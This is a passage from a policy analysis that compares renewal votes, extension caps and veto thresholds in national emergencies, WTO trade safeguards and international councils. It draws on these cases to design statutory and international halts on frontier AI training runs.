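French legislators also narrowed a measure as they learned more about it. After the attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. The police carried out thousands of searches without a judge's warrant, and an Assembly committee regularly collected figures on the results. In January 2016 its chairman said the measures were becoming less useful. The third renewal, in May, lasted only two months and dropped the power to search without a warrant.

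President François Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. Within a week the Assembly voted 489 to 26 to extend the emergency for six months, and the search power was restored. The votes in May and July suggest that legislators responded to evidence, but that a new attack could outweigh months of it.

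### Another law to use

France let the emergency expire in November 2017, after six renewals. By then, Johnson writes, it had already put warrantless restrictions on movement, the closure of religious establishments and security perimeters into ordinary law, where they no longer needed renewal. The Nice attack cannot explain this change. Johnson adds that the highest administrative court had promised the strictest review of such measures, but that a study of court decisions found judges applied a lower standard in nearly half of them.

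A legislature can reasonably make a power permanent after two years of use and a proper debate, and the French deadline may have helped by forcing that debate. But Parliament was choosing between a permanent law and losing powers it had come to regard as normal, so its vote does not show whether it would have created those powers in a quiet year.

South Africa's government never had to use the emergency clause, which requires a 60 percent vote from the second extension onwards, because it had another law available from the start. Under the clause, the African National Congress would have needed votes from other parties for those later extensions. After the 2019 election it held 230 of the 400 seats, ten short of 60 percent.

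This does not prove that the government was avoiding the vote, since Parliament had written the disaster law for events of this kind. A state of disaster also does not formally suspend constitutional rights, so people could still challenge the restrictions in court, and some did, with mixed success. In December 2020 a court held that a ban on selling tobacco had been unconstitutional, but the government had already lifted the ban in August. Judicial review can correct the law for future emergencies but may do little for people living under a short-lived restriction. Opposition votes could have influenced the rules while they were in force.

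### What cross-country studies can measure

Single cases may be unrepresentative, so economists have compared many countries. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, by Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, scores 351 past and present constitutions on an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means no effective limits. Three parts of the index measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and which events qualify. The other three measure what the government gains, based on whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the press or seize property. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71, while democracies and autocracies both average 0.31.

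Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes it easy. Other things being equal, countries with no emergency clause are also significantly more likely to declare an emergency than countries with one. So written limits seem to affect how often governments use emergency powers.

After allowing for the number of people affected, Bjørnskov and Voigt find that natural disasters kill more people where the executive gains more from declaring an emergency. Human rights also deteriorate more where emergencies are easy to declare. Disasters are a fairly good test because governments rarely cause them. Terrorism is a worse one because a government's policies can affect how many attacks it faces. Emergencies declared after terrorist attacks come with more repression, but Bjørnskov and Voigt could not establish whether they lead to fewer attacks.

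These results cover declarations, deaths and rights, not how long emergencies last. The index has no component for time limits or renewal votes. It gives a constitution the same score for legislative approval whether approval requires a bare majority or 80 percent, although the chapter says a full account should include the size of the majority. The index therefore cannot show whether Ackerman's proposal would work.

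There are also problems of selection:

- Countries choose their own constitutions. A country that writes strict limits may already have cautious politicians or a recent history of abuse, and either could reduce emergencies without any help from the text.

- Governments can use other laws. A researcher who counted only emergencies declared under the constitution would record none for South Africa during the pandemic, and might wrongly credit the 60 percent rule.

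- Governments avoid votes they expect to lose. Canada's revocation in 2022 may be an example. A count of failed renewals would miss most of the cases in which a vote restrained a government.

The broader pandemic record is somewhat encouraging. Horváth cites a worldwide survey in which the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg partly reject the conventional view that emergencies leave the executive in sole control. Their conclusion fits Spain better than Hungary.

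### When a vote changes the outcome

The main cases compare as follows.

| Emergency | Renewal rule | Renewals | Votes for and against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, since 2022 | Three quarters of deputies, every 30 days | 57 | 57 of 60 in favour in October 2026 | Still in force |
| Hungary (war), 2022–26 | Two thirds of members present, up to 180 days | 7 since November 2022 | 127–56 at the last | Expired under a new government, which made the decrees law |
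| South Africa, 2020–22 | A minister's notice, monthly | More than 20 | None | Government ended it |
| France, 2015–17 | Simple majority, for periods set by law | 6 | 551–6 at the first | Expired after some powers became permanent |
| Spain, spring 2020 | Simple majority, every 15 days | 6 | 321–0, falling to 177–155 | Ended after concessions |
| Spain, 2020–21 | Simple majority, once for six months | 1 | 194–53 | Expired, and a court later rejected the extension |
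| US surveillance powers, to 2020 | Ordinary law, at varying intervals | Several | 278–136 in the House, 80–16 in the Senate | Lapsed because the houses did not agree on a text |

The size of the required majority is a poor predictor of whether repeated votes restrain a government. Votes were most effective in Spain, which had one of the lowest thresholds, and are least effective in El Salvador, which has the highest. Their effect depended on how many votes the government needed from legislators it did not control. Legislators setting a threshold cannot know how many seats the opposition will hold in a future emergency.

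Short intervals between votes give opposition seats more effect, as Spain's two emergencies show, but they cannot make up for a lack of seats. El Salvador's legislature has voted to extend its emergency every 30 days for more than four years. Information can also help opponents of an emergency, but only if they have enough votes to act on it. Every member of the Hungarian parliament could read the near-identical reasons for each renewal, and in 2024 an opposition member urged the government to return to ordinary governance, but the opposition lacked the votes to force it to do so. In the United States, where neither party could rely on all its own members, new information led to a change in the law.

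Repeated votes can fail to restrain a government if another law gives it similar powers without a vote. A government that expects a difficult vote has a good reason to use that law instead. This risk is probably greatest where the renewal vote is strict and the opposition is strong.

For a training halt, requiring a simple-majority vote every month or two could be an effective check in a divided legislature. If the government controls the legislature, even an 80 percent requirement might be a formality, and the developer would need a court or an independent body to review the evidence. The legislature should also require the agency to report what it has learned since the last vote. If the report repeats the previous one, as Hungary's memoranda did, members will know that nobody has used the time to find out whether the model is safe.

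## Do caps on extensions hold? Trade safeguards

A government with enough seats can keep winning renewal votes, as El Salvador's has. A cap on extensions should stop even such a government, because no majority can renew the measure after a certain date.

International trade law has had such a cap since 1995. It applies to safeguards, which are temporary import restrictions that a government imposes to protect an industry from a surge of foreign goods, even if the exporters have not cheated. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, uses the phrase "honest protectionism" for safeguards because the government admits that its industry is struggling to compete. Protected industries usually want to keep their protection, so the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on limits.

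### From 200 days to eight years

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* has nine main rules, each aimed at a particular abuse.

1. Provisional measures. If delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, a government can act on a preliminary finding for up to 200 days. It should use a tariff, and refund the money promptly if the full investigation does not find that imports caused or threatened serious injury. A government therefore cannot profit from a weak case.

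2. Investigation. Officials must give public notice, hear from importers and exporters, and publish their reasons. A threat of injury must rest on facts, "not merely on allegation, conjecture or remote possibility".

3. First period. A safeguard can last as long as necessary, up to four years. The provisional period counts towards this, so officials gain nothing by stretching the stage at which they know least.

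4. Extension. A new investigation must find that the safeguard is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting to competition. An industry that simply waits behind the tariff should lose it.

5. Cap. All the periods together cannot exceed eight years, or ten for a developing country.

6. Loosening. A government must relax any safeguard of more than a year at regular intervals, and review one of more than three years by its midpoint. An extended safeguard cannot be stricter than it was at the end of the first period. The industry cannot count on full protection until the last day, and the end comes as less of a shock.

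7. Waiting period. The government cannot restrict the same product again for as long as the last safeguard lasted, and for at least two years. Without this rule it could let a safeguard lapse for a day and start again. There is an exception for measures of 180 days or less, which can return a year after the last one began if the government has not used more than two in five years.

8. Compensation. The government must try to offer the exporting countries something of similar value, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If they cannot agree within 30 days, the exporting countries can withdraw trade concessions of similar value. They must wait three years to do so if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

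9. Substitutes. Governments used to avoid the safeguard rules by pressing another country to limit its own exports "voluntarily". The agreement bans these deals, although the EU could keep one on Japanese cars until the end of 1999. It does not cover measures that governments take under other WTO rules, and this gap later became important for steel.

The importing country's own officials investigate and decide on a safeguard, without a vote by any wider body. The WTO's Committee on Safeguards receives their notices and can check whether they followed the procedure if an affected country asks. Exporting countries can also bring a legal case, but blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body have disrupted the dispute system.

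### A price that rises with time

The agreement relies on the threat of retaliation, rather than the votes Ackerman would require, to keep safeguards short. For the first three years, a government may face no retaliation for a lawful safeguard against rising imports. After that, other countries can retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs on its whisky or wheat, which gives its distillers and farmers a reason to lobby against the safeguard. Meanwhile, the loosening rule shrinks the protection, so the government risks retaliation for a smaller benefit. *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT*, a legal commentary (Piérola-Castro, 2022), describes the rules on duration as a system of incentives for keeping safeguards relatively short.

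Other countries impose the retaliation, so a party that controls its own legislature cannot vote it away. But retaliation does not give anyone a veto, because a government convinced it needs the restriction can accept the retaliation and keep the restriction in place until the cap.

But a small country can do little harm to a large one by retaliating. The penalty for keeping a safeguard also rises only once, after three years, and may fall later, since retaliation must roughly match the trade the safeguard blocks.

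### European steel, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the United States raised its tariffs on steel, and the European Commission expected exporters to send more steel to Europe. That July it introduced a provisional safeguard, and on 31 January 2019 it adopted a full one. Quotas for 26 categories of steel let exporters sell the EU roughly their usual amounts duty-free, with a 25 percent tariff on anything above that.

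When the first period ended in June 2021, the Commission extended the safeguard for three years, and in 2024 it added two more. The threat of retaliation evidently did not deter the Commission, perhaps because the quotas let in so much of the usual trade that exporters had little damage to retaliate for.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1782* (2024) gives the reasons for the second extension. Fourteen member states had asked for the review, and the Commission collected more than 100 questionnaires from steelmakers. Their output had fallen by 14 percent between 2021 and 2023, and their profits had fallen from 9.4 percent of turnover to 0.3 percent. But imports had fallen too, by 17 percent, and exporters were using less than half of their duty-free quotas. Some parties argued that the pressure from imports had eased.

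The Commission replied that imports still held about a fifth of the market, compared with 16.4 percent before the full safeguard. It also argued that an extension does not require a new rise in imports, only a finding that ending the safeguard would probably cause serious injury. This is partly reasonable, because a restriction that works will prevent the surge that justified it. But it makes a safeguard easier to extend than to start, because a forecast of injury is enough without a new surge. The forecast was also open to doubt while exporters were leaving so much of their quota unused, although the quotas for some products filled.

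The Commission cited plant closures, modernisation and better energy efficiency as evidence that the industry was adjusting. Critics objected that steelmakers were mostly complying with environmental law, and the Commission answered that one investment can serve several purposes. In 2024 the Commission counted a fall in capacity of 5.2 million tonnes between 2018 and 2023 as a sign of adjustment, but the law that replaced the safeguard in 2026 cited a loss of more than 30 million tonnes since 2018 as a sign of crisis.

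Legal challenges achieved little. In April 2022 the WTO ruled that parts of the safeguard broke the agreement, and the Commission amended those parts and kept the rest. In 2024 one party argued that the agreement allows only one extension because it uses "extension" in the singular. The Commission pointed out that the phrase is "any extension", which may allow several. No WTO ruling had settled the question.

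The loosening rule had more effect. By 2024 the quotas had grown by almost 25 percent while European steel consumption had fallen by 17 percent, according to the trade news site MiningSEE. The Commission then slowed the yearly increase from 4 percent to 1 percent, but the earlier increases had already made the safeguard a fairly mild restriction.

The eight-year cap held. The Commission acknowledged in 2024 that it could not extend the safeguard beyond 30 June 2026, and the safeguard ended on that date. Britain inherited the same restrictions when it left the EU, but this did not restart the eight years. EUROMETAL's *UK extends safeguard, Ukraine suspension to 2026* reports that the British limit was also June 2026.

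The next day a stricter system took effect under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384* (2026), whose text describes it as a replacement for the safeguard.

| | Safeguard, until 30 June 2026 | Replacement, from 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty above the quota | 25% | 50% |
| Duty-free quota per year | About 35 million tonnes in 2024 | 18.3 million tonnes |
| Categories of steel | 28 by the end | 30 |
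| Adopted by | The Commission | The European Parliament and the Council |
| End date | 30 June 2026 | None |

(The 2024 quota is an estimate based on the 47 percent cut that the Commission reports.)

The waiting period would have barred a new steel safeguard until the middle of 2034. The EU instead used Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, which lets a member renegotiate its promised tariff limits. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms* reports one member's complaint that overcapacity in other countries was forcing governments to use this article. In August, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1930* (2026) added separate safeguards on steel from some countries that have free trade agreements with the EU. An official web page about the replacement is even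 titled *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries*.

The cap therefore ended the safeguard, but much stronger protection replaced it immediately. The cap did change who made the decision, because the Commission had adopted the safeguard and both extensions, while the replacement needed the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Supporters can also argue that if the problem is permanent, the honest response is to pass a permanent law. According to the new regulation, the world's excess steelmaking capacity is expected to grow from 602 million tonnes in 2024 to 721 million by 2027.

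The EU gave up several limits in the process. The law firm CMS's *Unprecedented EU Steel Regulation targets global overcapacity* notes that the new regulation has no fixed expiry date. It has no schedule for loosening either. The Commission must evaluate it by June 2029 and every three years after that, and may then propose changes, but the import duty continues if it proposes none.

### An American surcharge with a 150-day limit

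Section 122 of the US Trade Act of 1974 has a much shorter cap of 150 days. The president can add a surcharge of up to 15 percent to imports for that period if the country has a "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficit, meaning that it pays far more to the rest of the world than it receives. Only Congress can extend the surcharge, as EY's *US implements global 10 percent import tariff under Section 122* (2026) explains.

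President Trump used this power in February 2026, after the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. His proclamation of 20 February imposed a 10 percent surcharge from 24 February to 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Implements Temporary Import Duties Under Section 122* (2026). The White House (2026) said the surcharge would stem the flow of dollars abroad and bring production home. Trump also announced on social media that the rate would rise to 15 percent, as JD Supra's *Trump Issues 10% Tariffs on Goods from All Countries* (2026) notes, but it was still 10 percent when the surcharge expired.

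Congress did not extend the surcharge. A week before the deadline, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that members were unlikely to extend it with an election coming and voters unhappy about prices. The administration was already preparing tariffs under Section 301 of the same act, which covers countries whose trade practices the administration finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". These tariffs do not expire after 150 days.

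On 23 July the administration announced Section 301 tariffs on 60 countries, citing forced labour (Datoc, 2026, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*). Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) describes the tariffs as a continuation of the existing rate for most major trading partners. In *Trump's New Tariffs*, Froman (2026) judged that the new and planned duties came close to those the Supreme Court had struck down.

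The official reason for the tariff changed from the balance of payments in February to forced labour in July. The administration seems to have chosen the tariff first and the justification afterwards. The deadline still had some effect, because Section 301 requires a finding about each country's conduct. Froman, a former US trade representative, had expected the administration to turn to powers that were slower and more cumbersome but legally firmer.

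The EU and the United States both stopped collecting the old duty when its time limit expired, rather than arguing that time had not run out, as presidents have done with the 60-day limit on military action. A likely reason is that importers can sue to recover money paid under an unlawful tariff, and the administration had to refund them after the February ruling. But in both cases the restriction returned under another law, which fits Scheppele's account of emergency powers.

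### How often governments use safeguards

Two cases are too few to show how many safeguards run to the limit. The WTO's *Safeguard Measures by Reporting Member* counts 213 safeguards from 1995 to 2023, with Indonesia (28), India (24) and Türkiye (20) imposing the most. It gives the year of each measure but not how long it lasted or whether the government extended it. At a committee meeting in October 2023, China, Japan and Australia expressed concern about "numerous extensions", according to Freight News' *WTO Safeguard Measures Report*.

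The total is low, at about seven a year worldwide. Bown (2002) argued that governments used safeguards less than other trade restrictions in large part because of the rules for anti-dumping duties, which apply to goods that foreign companies export at unfairly low prices. A government that imposes those duties owes no compensation and can renew them with no cap on their total length. The legal scholar Alan Sykes argued that WTO rulings had also created "nearly insurmountable hurdles" to lawful safeguards. The strict limits on safeguards had encouraged governments to use anti-dumping duties instead.

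Safeguard investigations have recently become more common. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* counts 21 new investigations in roughly the first half of 2026, compared with 4 in all of 2022 and 14 in 2025. At that rate, 2026 would pass the record of 34, set in 2002. The paper cannot fully explain the increase but suggests that Chinese exports are part of the cause.

### Which clauses would suit a training halt

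A statute on emergency halts could easily adopt the safeguards rule that the provisional period counts towards the total. Without that rule, an agency could prolong the first stage of a halt, when its evidence is weakest. The statute should also state how many extensions it allows, to avoid the argument over how many "any extension" permits.

The double test for an extension is the most useful clause, but for a halt on training, the burden of proof would need to fall on a different party. Steelmakers wanted to keep their safeguard, so they had a reason to show that they were adjusting. A halted developer wants the halt to end, so if an extension required proof that the developer was making its model safer, it could end the halt by doing nothing. The agency should have to show that the danger remains and that it has used the time to test the model. A separate body should judge the evidence,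 since the Commission assessed its own safeguard and repeatedly found reasons to continue. A forecast should not be enough, because a model that nobody is training will cause no incidents, and the agency could always claim that the halt prevented them.

Loosening restrictions on a fixed schedule works for steel because a few percent more imports do only a little more harm. But a small increase in computing power might be enough for a model to gain a dangerous ability. The agency could still loosen a halt in steps, starting with a fixed amount of computation for safety tests, if the model had to pass a test before each step. It should be able to tighten the halt again, but only on new evidence.

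Copying the waiting period would be dangerous, because after a one-year halt the agency could not stop the same model again for two years, whatever it turned out to be able to do. Requiring new evidence for a second order would prevent most of the same abuse with less risk. The exception for short measures suggests also limiting how many emergency orders an agency can issue against one model in a given period.

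Making the agency pay more compensation for each extension could help where the government controls the legislature and renewal votes restrain nobody. For example, the agency might pay nothing towards the developer's idle chips during the first period, half the cost during the first extension and the full cost after that. An agency with strong evidence of a catastrophic danger would have good reason to pay, while one with a weak case might let the training run resume. The payments would need a ceiling, or the agency might be unable to afford a necessary halt on a very large run. Compensation between countries should be money or trade concessions. WTO rules let an exporting country respond to a safeguard by suspending an equivalent obligation, but a government whose company had to stop training should not be able to respond by allowing a different dangerous run.

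A cap also has to cover measures that could substitute for the one it limits. The Agreement on Safeguards bans voluntary export restraints but leaves other WTO rules available, and the EU used one of them for steel. If a statute on training halts counts the days a model has been under restriction, it should include days under licensing conditions or informal requests from officials to wait. The legislature could replace the halt with a new law, but that law should have its own expiry date, which the EU's steel regulation lacks.

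## Who gains a veto when the threshold rises?

If an international agency could halt training runs, a council of governments would probably vote on whether to renew each halt. As in a parliament, raising the required majority would let a smaller minority block renewal. But on a council, that minority might include the government of the country where the halted company is based. The number of allies that government would need depends on the size of the council, the threshold and how the council counts votes.

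### Counting the blockers

Suppose a council has n members with one vote each, and a renewal needs at least a share q of all the votes. The number of votes needed is n × q, rounded up to a whole number. A group can block the renewal if too few members remain outside it to reach that number:

smallest blocking group = n − votes needed + 1

In a council of 35 with a 70 percent threshold, a renewal needs 25 votes, because 35 × 0.7 is 24.5. If 11 members refuse, only 24 are left and the renewal fails. A simple majority means more than half, so an even-numbered council needs half the votes plus one.

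The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members and the Security Council has 15. The examples below assume councils of those sizes, with equal votes and no vetoes.

| Threshold | Votes needed of 35 | Blockers | Votes needed of 15 | Blockers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 18 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 60% | 21 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 70% | 25 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 80% | 28 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
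| Unanimity | 35 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

A government that wants to free its own company from a restriction already counts as one blocking vote. With an 80 percent threshold, it needs seven allies in the larger council but only three in the smaller one.

Abstentions can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a renewal needs 80 percent and seven of the 35 members abstain. If the threshold is a share of all members, the renewal needs 28 votes, so a single "no" from the remaining 28 members defeats it. If the threshold is a share of the votes cast, 23 votes are enough, and it takes six "no" votes to block. Absences have the same effect. Many governments would rather abstain than offend a powerful country, so counting all members makes a halt considerably easier to end. But if only votes cast count and just ten members vote, eight of them can renew the halt. A council that counts this way needs a minimum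 attendance, although opponents might then stay away to prevent a vote.

### When some members have more votes

Some international bodies give larger members more votes. A hypothetical council of six might split 100 votes 40, 20, 10, 10, 10 and 10. A group can block a renewal if the other members' votes fall short of the threshold.

| Threshold | Can the largest member block alone? | Smallest blocking group without it |
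|---|---|---|
| 60% | No, it needs one ally | The 20-vote member and three others |
| 70% | Yes | The 20-vote member and two others |
| 80% | Yes | The 20-vote member and one other, or three 10-vote members |

At 60 percent, the five smaller members can renew a measure without the largest, provided they all agree. At 70 percent they cannot, since they have only 60 votes between them. (All the weights are multiples of ten, so a simple majority also takes 60 votes, and Ackerman's first increase would change nothing here.)

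As the threshold rises, the largest member gains a veto over renewals but has more trouble getting one passed, because the other members can also block more easily. Its vote therefore decides the result in fewer cases. The other five members can split between "yes" and "no" in 32 ways, and the largest member's vote decides the result in 26 of them at 60 percent, 20 at 70 percent and 12 at 80 percent.

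The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crises, requires 70 percent of the votes for some decisions and 85 percent for others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Any member with more than 15 percent of the votes can block a decision that needs 85 percent, and the United States has about 16.5 percent. To block a decision that needs 70 percent, it would need allies with roughly another 14 percent. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Leech, who found that the 85 percent rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. Leech also found that American voting power falls steeply as the threshold rises, for the same reason as in the council of six.

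Choosing voting weights would be awkward for an AI agency. Allocating votes by computing power would favour the countries whose companies are most likely to be under a halt. The weights could also become outdated. The same paper cites Rapkin and Strand, who argued in 2003 that the IMF's voting system had not kept up with East Asia's economic growth. Computing power can shift between countries much faster than that.

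### The government behind the halted company

Members of a parliament who block a renewal usually have no company of their own to protect, so their refusal is some evidence that a good part of the country no longer believes in the emergency, which is what Ackerman wants the vote to measure. A government's refusal is weaker evidence if the government is protecting its own industry.

This conflict of interest would arise in nearly every case. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and expects regulators to be able to concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Those companies are based in very few countries. A halt would almost always threaten jobs, tax revenue and perhaps military plans in one of them. That country's government would probably also know more about the model than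 the rest of the council, and could present its refusal to back the halt as an expert judgement.

The governments voting to continue the halt may be just as self-interested. If a halt on an American model gives Chinese developers three months to catch up, a Chinese vote to renew it is poor evidence that the model is dangerous. The same is true of an American vote to renew a halt on a Chinese model. A veto protects a country against rivals who would prolong a halt for their own advantage.

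There is also a practical case for the veto. The leading AI countries might refuse to join an agency that could halt their companies without their consent. Without those countries, the agency would have very few large training runs to halt. The founders of the United Nations accepted vetoes for the great powers partly for this reason, and the agreement by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China one each.

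Belfield suggests another way to attract members, which is to let only countries that meet the agency's standards import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. This might persuade many importers to join without a veto. It could even appeal to China by offering a path to relaxing the American-led export controls. But it gives the United States little reason to join, since the companies that dominate the chip supply chain are American or based in allied countries. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely anyway, given the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the export controls and Western fears of Chinese spying.

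An escalating supermajority could be a compromise. A government might accept a first 30-day halt that it could not block if it knew that it would need only a few allies to end the halt at the third renewal. People who expect the danger to last longer would see the ease of ending the halt as the rule's main defect.

### Two Russian vetoes

The Security Council has more experience than any other body with renewals that one interested government can block. Two recent examples involved an aid operation and a panel of experts, which were not emergency restrictions but would expire unless the Council renewed them.

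In 2014 the Council authorised the UN to bring aid into parts of Syria outside the government's control without its consent. Security Council Report's *August 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) describes how renewing this mandate became harder from 2017. China and Syria's ally Russia argued that aid without consent undermined Syria's sovereignty. By 2020 only one of the original four border crossings was still in the mandate. A Russian veto had become a normal part of the bargaining and usually led to another draft that Russia would accept.

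In 2023 Switzerland and Brazil proposed a 12-month renewal, and Russia wanted six months. The Security Council's ten elected members supported nine months as a compromise. The mandate expired on 10 July. The next day 13 members voted for the nine-month renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Russia's six-month draft received two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. The American representative said the operation had been helping 2.7 million people a month.

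This time Russia stopped bargaining. On 13 July Syria allowed the UN to use the same crossing for six months, with conditions. One was that the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise aid distribution, although neither was present in that part of the country. The lapse gave Syria, Russia's ally, the control over aid that it had lacked for nine years under the mandate, so Russia had little reason to make concessions.

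The other veto came in March 2024, when Russia blocked the renewal of a panel of eight experts. The panel had helped the Council monitor its sanctions on North Korea since 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records that members had renewed it unanimously for 14 years. This time 13 voted in favour and China abstained. The United States said Russia's reason was obvious, as the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. Russia called the panel biased and the sanctions outdated. It had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire after a year unless the Council renewed them.

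The Associated Press (2024) reported that the sanctions remained in force after the panel ended. They had no end date, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt to lift them. An AI agency should therefore give its inspectors a mandate at least as long as the halt they monitor. Otherwise, a government that could not end the halt might still be able to end the inspections.

An 80 percent threshold would have changed the result of both votes. Thirteen of the 15 members, or 87 percent, voted in favor, and 12 would have been enough. To block either measure, Russia would have needed two members besides China to withhold their support. But Russia was fairly isolated on both questions. The United States or China could probably find three allies much more easily if one of its leading companies were under a halt.

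### Europe's renewals

The European Union requires even wider agreement for its sanctions on Russia, since any of its 27 members can block a renewal by voting against it, though not by abstaining. Until this year the sanctions came up for renewal every six months.

In March 2026 Hungary and Slovakia held up the renewal of travel bans and asset freezes, demanding that the EU take several Russian oligarchs off the list, according to Polskie Radio's *EU prolongs individual Russia sanctions for six months* (2026). Governments agreed on the last day. The Council dropped two people and removed five who had died, leaving about 2,600 people and organisations on the list, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

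The broader economic sanctions were easier to renew in June, after Hungary's change of government. The German broadcaster ntv reports in *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) that the EU extended them for 12 months for the first time. It remarks that the six-monthly votes had given critical governments an opportunity for blackmail.

The individual listings, by then about 3,000, led to another dispute in September. Ambassadors could not agree on a six-month renewal and extended the deadline by seven days, to 22 September, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026). Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026) attributes the deadlock to France and Slovakia. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) instead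 names France and Luxembourg as the countries that wanted the businessmen Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman off the list. On the final day, ambassadors agreed to remove both men and extend the other listings for 36 months.

The sanctions survived all these disputes, so a measure that most governments want can last even when 27 governments each hold a veto. But the holdouts won concessions. Latvia strongly opposed removing the two men and could have vetoed the renewal, but that would have put thousands of listings at risk to keep two. A threat to block renewal is most credible from a government that would not mind the measure lapsing. The government of a company under a training halt might even want the halt to lapse, and would then have no reason to bargain, much like Russia over Syria in 2023.

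With a 36-month term, governments will have the opportunity to bargain once in three years instead of about six times. But people who should not be on the list may have to wait longer for governments to reconsider their cases.

The EU had already stopped relying on unanimity for one important measure. It froze the assets of Russia's central bank in 2022 and had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months. On 12 December 2025 it froze them instead under Article 122 of an EU treaty, which allows decisions by qualified majority, as SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute, explains. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes Article 122 as an emergency clause for economic difficulties, such as energy shortages, rather than a sanctions power. A qualified majority normally means 55 percent of member states (at least 15 of the 27) with 65 percent of the EU's population, so no single government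 can block a decision.

The change protected the freeze from a veto, but Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze was still mainly foreign policy and that the EU had exceeded its powers. It adds that this could weaken a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for which the assets serve as security. SIEPS warns that outvoted governments may retaliate by blocking other decisions that need unanimity, and that Article 122 allows too little democratic control and openness. Hungary and Slovakia held up the listings three months later, although their stated demand was about oligarchs. When one government can block a decision, the others have a strong reason to use a different law, as British ministers did when they faced strict checks during the pandemic.

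### Limiting a self-interested veto

The UN Charter requires countries to abstain from some votes on disputes to which they are a party. A similar rule for the halted company's government would do little to stop it from blocking a renewal in a council with equal votes. In a council of 15 with an 80 percent threshold, a renewal needs 12 votes, so the government needs three allies to block it. If the government cannot vote, a renewal needs 12 of the remaining 14 votes, so three allies can still block it. At every threshold on Ackerman's schedule, in councils of 15 or 35, losing its vote means the government needs at most one more ally.

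In the council of six with unequal votes, barring the largest member from voting transfers its veto to the member with 20 votes. The five remaining members have 60 votes in total, so a 70 percent majority requires 42. Without the 20-vote member, the others have only 40. That member may be the barred government's closest ally or its main rival.

The rule would also need a careful definition of who has a stake. Russia was not the country receiving aid in 2023 or the country under sanctions in 2024, so a narrow definition would have let it vote both times. For a training halt, countries with a stake could include those that host the company's headquarters or data centre, supply its chips or have a competing developer. Barring them all would remove from the vote most of the governments that understand the technology.

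A double majority is more promising. A renewal might need 60 percent of all members and a majority of the countries that host the largest training runs. If there were five host countries, any three of them could block a renewal, but one alone could not. Countries with no AI industry could not extend a halt that most hosts opposed. The rule fails if there are only two hosts, because a majority would require both and each would have a veto.

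A ceiling on the escalator would keep the threshold from rising beyond, say, 60 percent. In a council with unequal votes, the ceiling has to be low enough for the other members to reach it without the largest. In the council of six, that means 60 percent. At the IMF, where the United States is the largest member, it would mean about 83 percent, so an 80 percent threshold would remove the American veto. But with a 60 percent ceiling, a bloc with 60 percent of the votes could keep a rival's company under a halt for as long as it liked. In an agency made up mostly of US allies, this would be a serious worry for any other country that joined.

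A reverse vote goes furthest, because the halt continues unless a stated majority votes to end it. The table compares how many allies the halted company's government would need to end the halt in a council of 15 if every eligible member votes.

| Rule | Allies needed to end the halt |
|---|---|
| Any member can veto a renewal | None |
| Renewal needs 80% | 3 |
| Renewal needs 80%, and the government cannot vote | 3 |
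| Renewal needs 60% and a majority of five host countries | 2 other hosts, or any 6 members |
| Renewal needs 60% | 6 |
| Reverse vote, with 60% needed to end the halt | 8 |

A reverse vote gives the company's government the least power to end a halt, but any seven members could keep the halt in force, even if all seven were competitors. A 60 percent ceiling is a better balance for a council with equal votes, since both sides need substantial support and nobody has to decide who has a conflict of interest. The leading AI countries might still object to needing six allies. If they do, and at least three countries host large training runs, a double majority would be the best compromise, because it protects the hosts as a group without letting any one of them end a halt alone.

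## What should happen when an AI training halt expires without a decision

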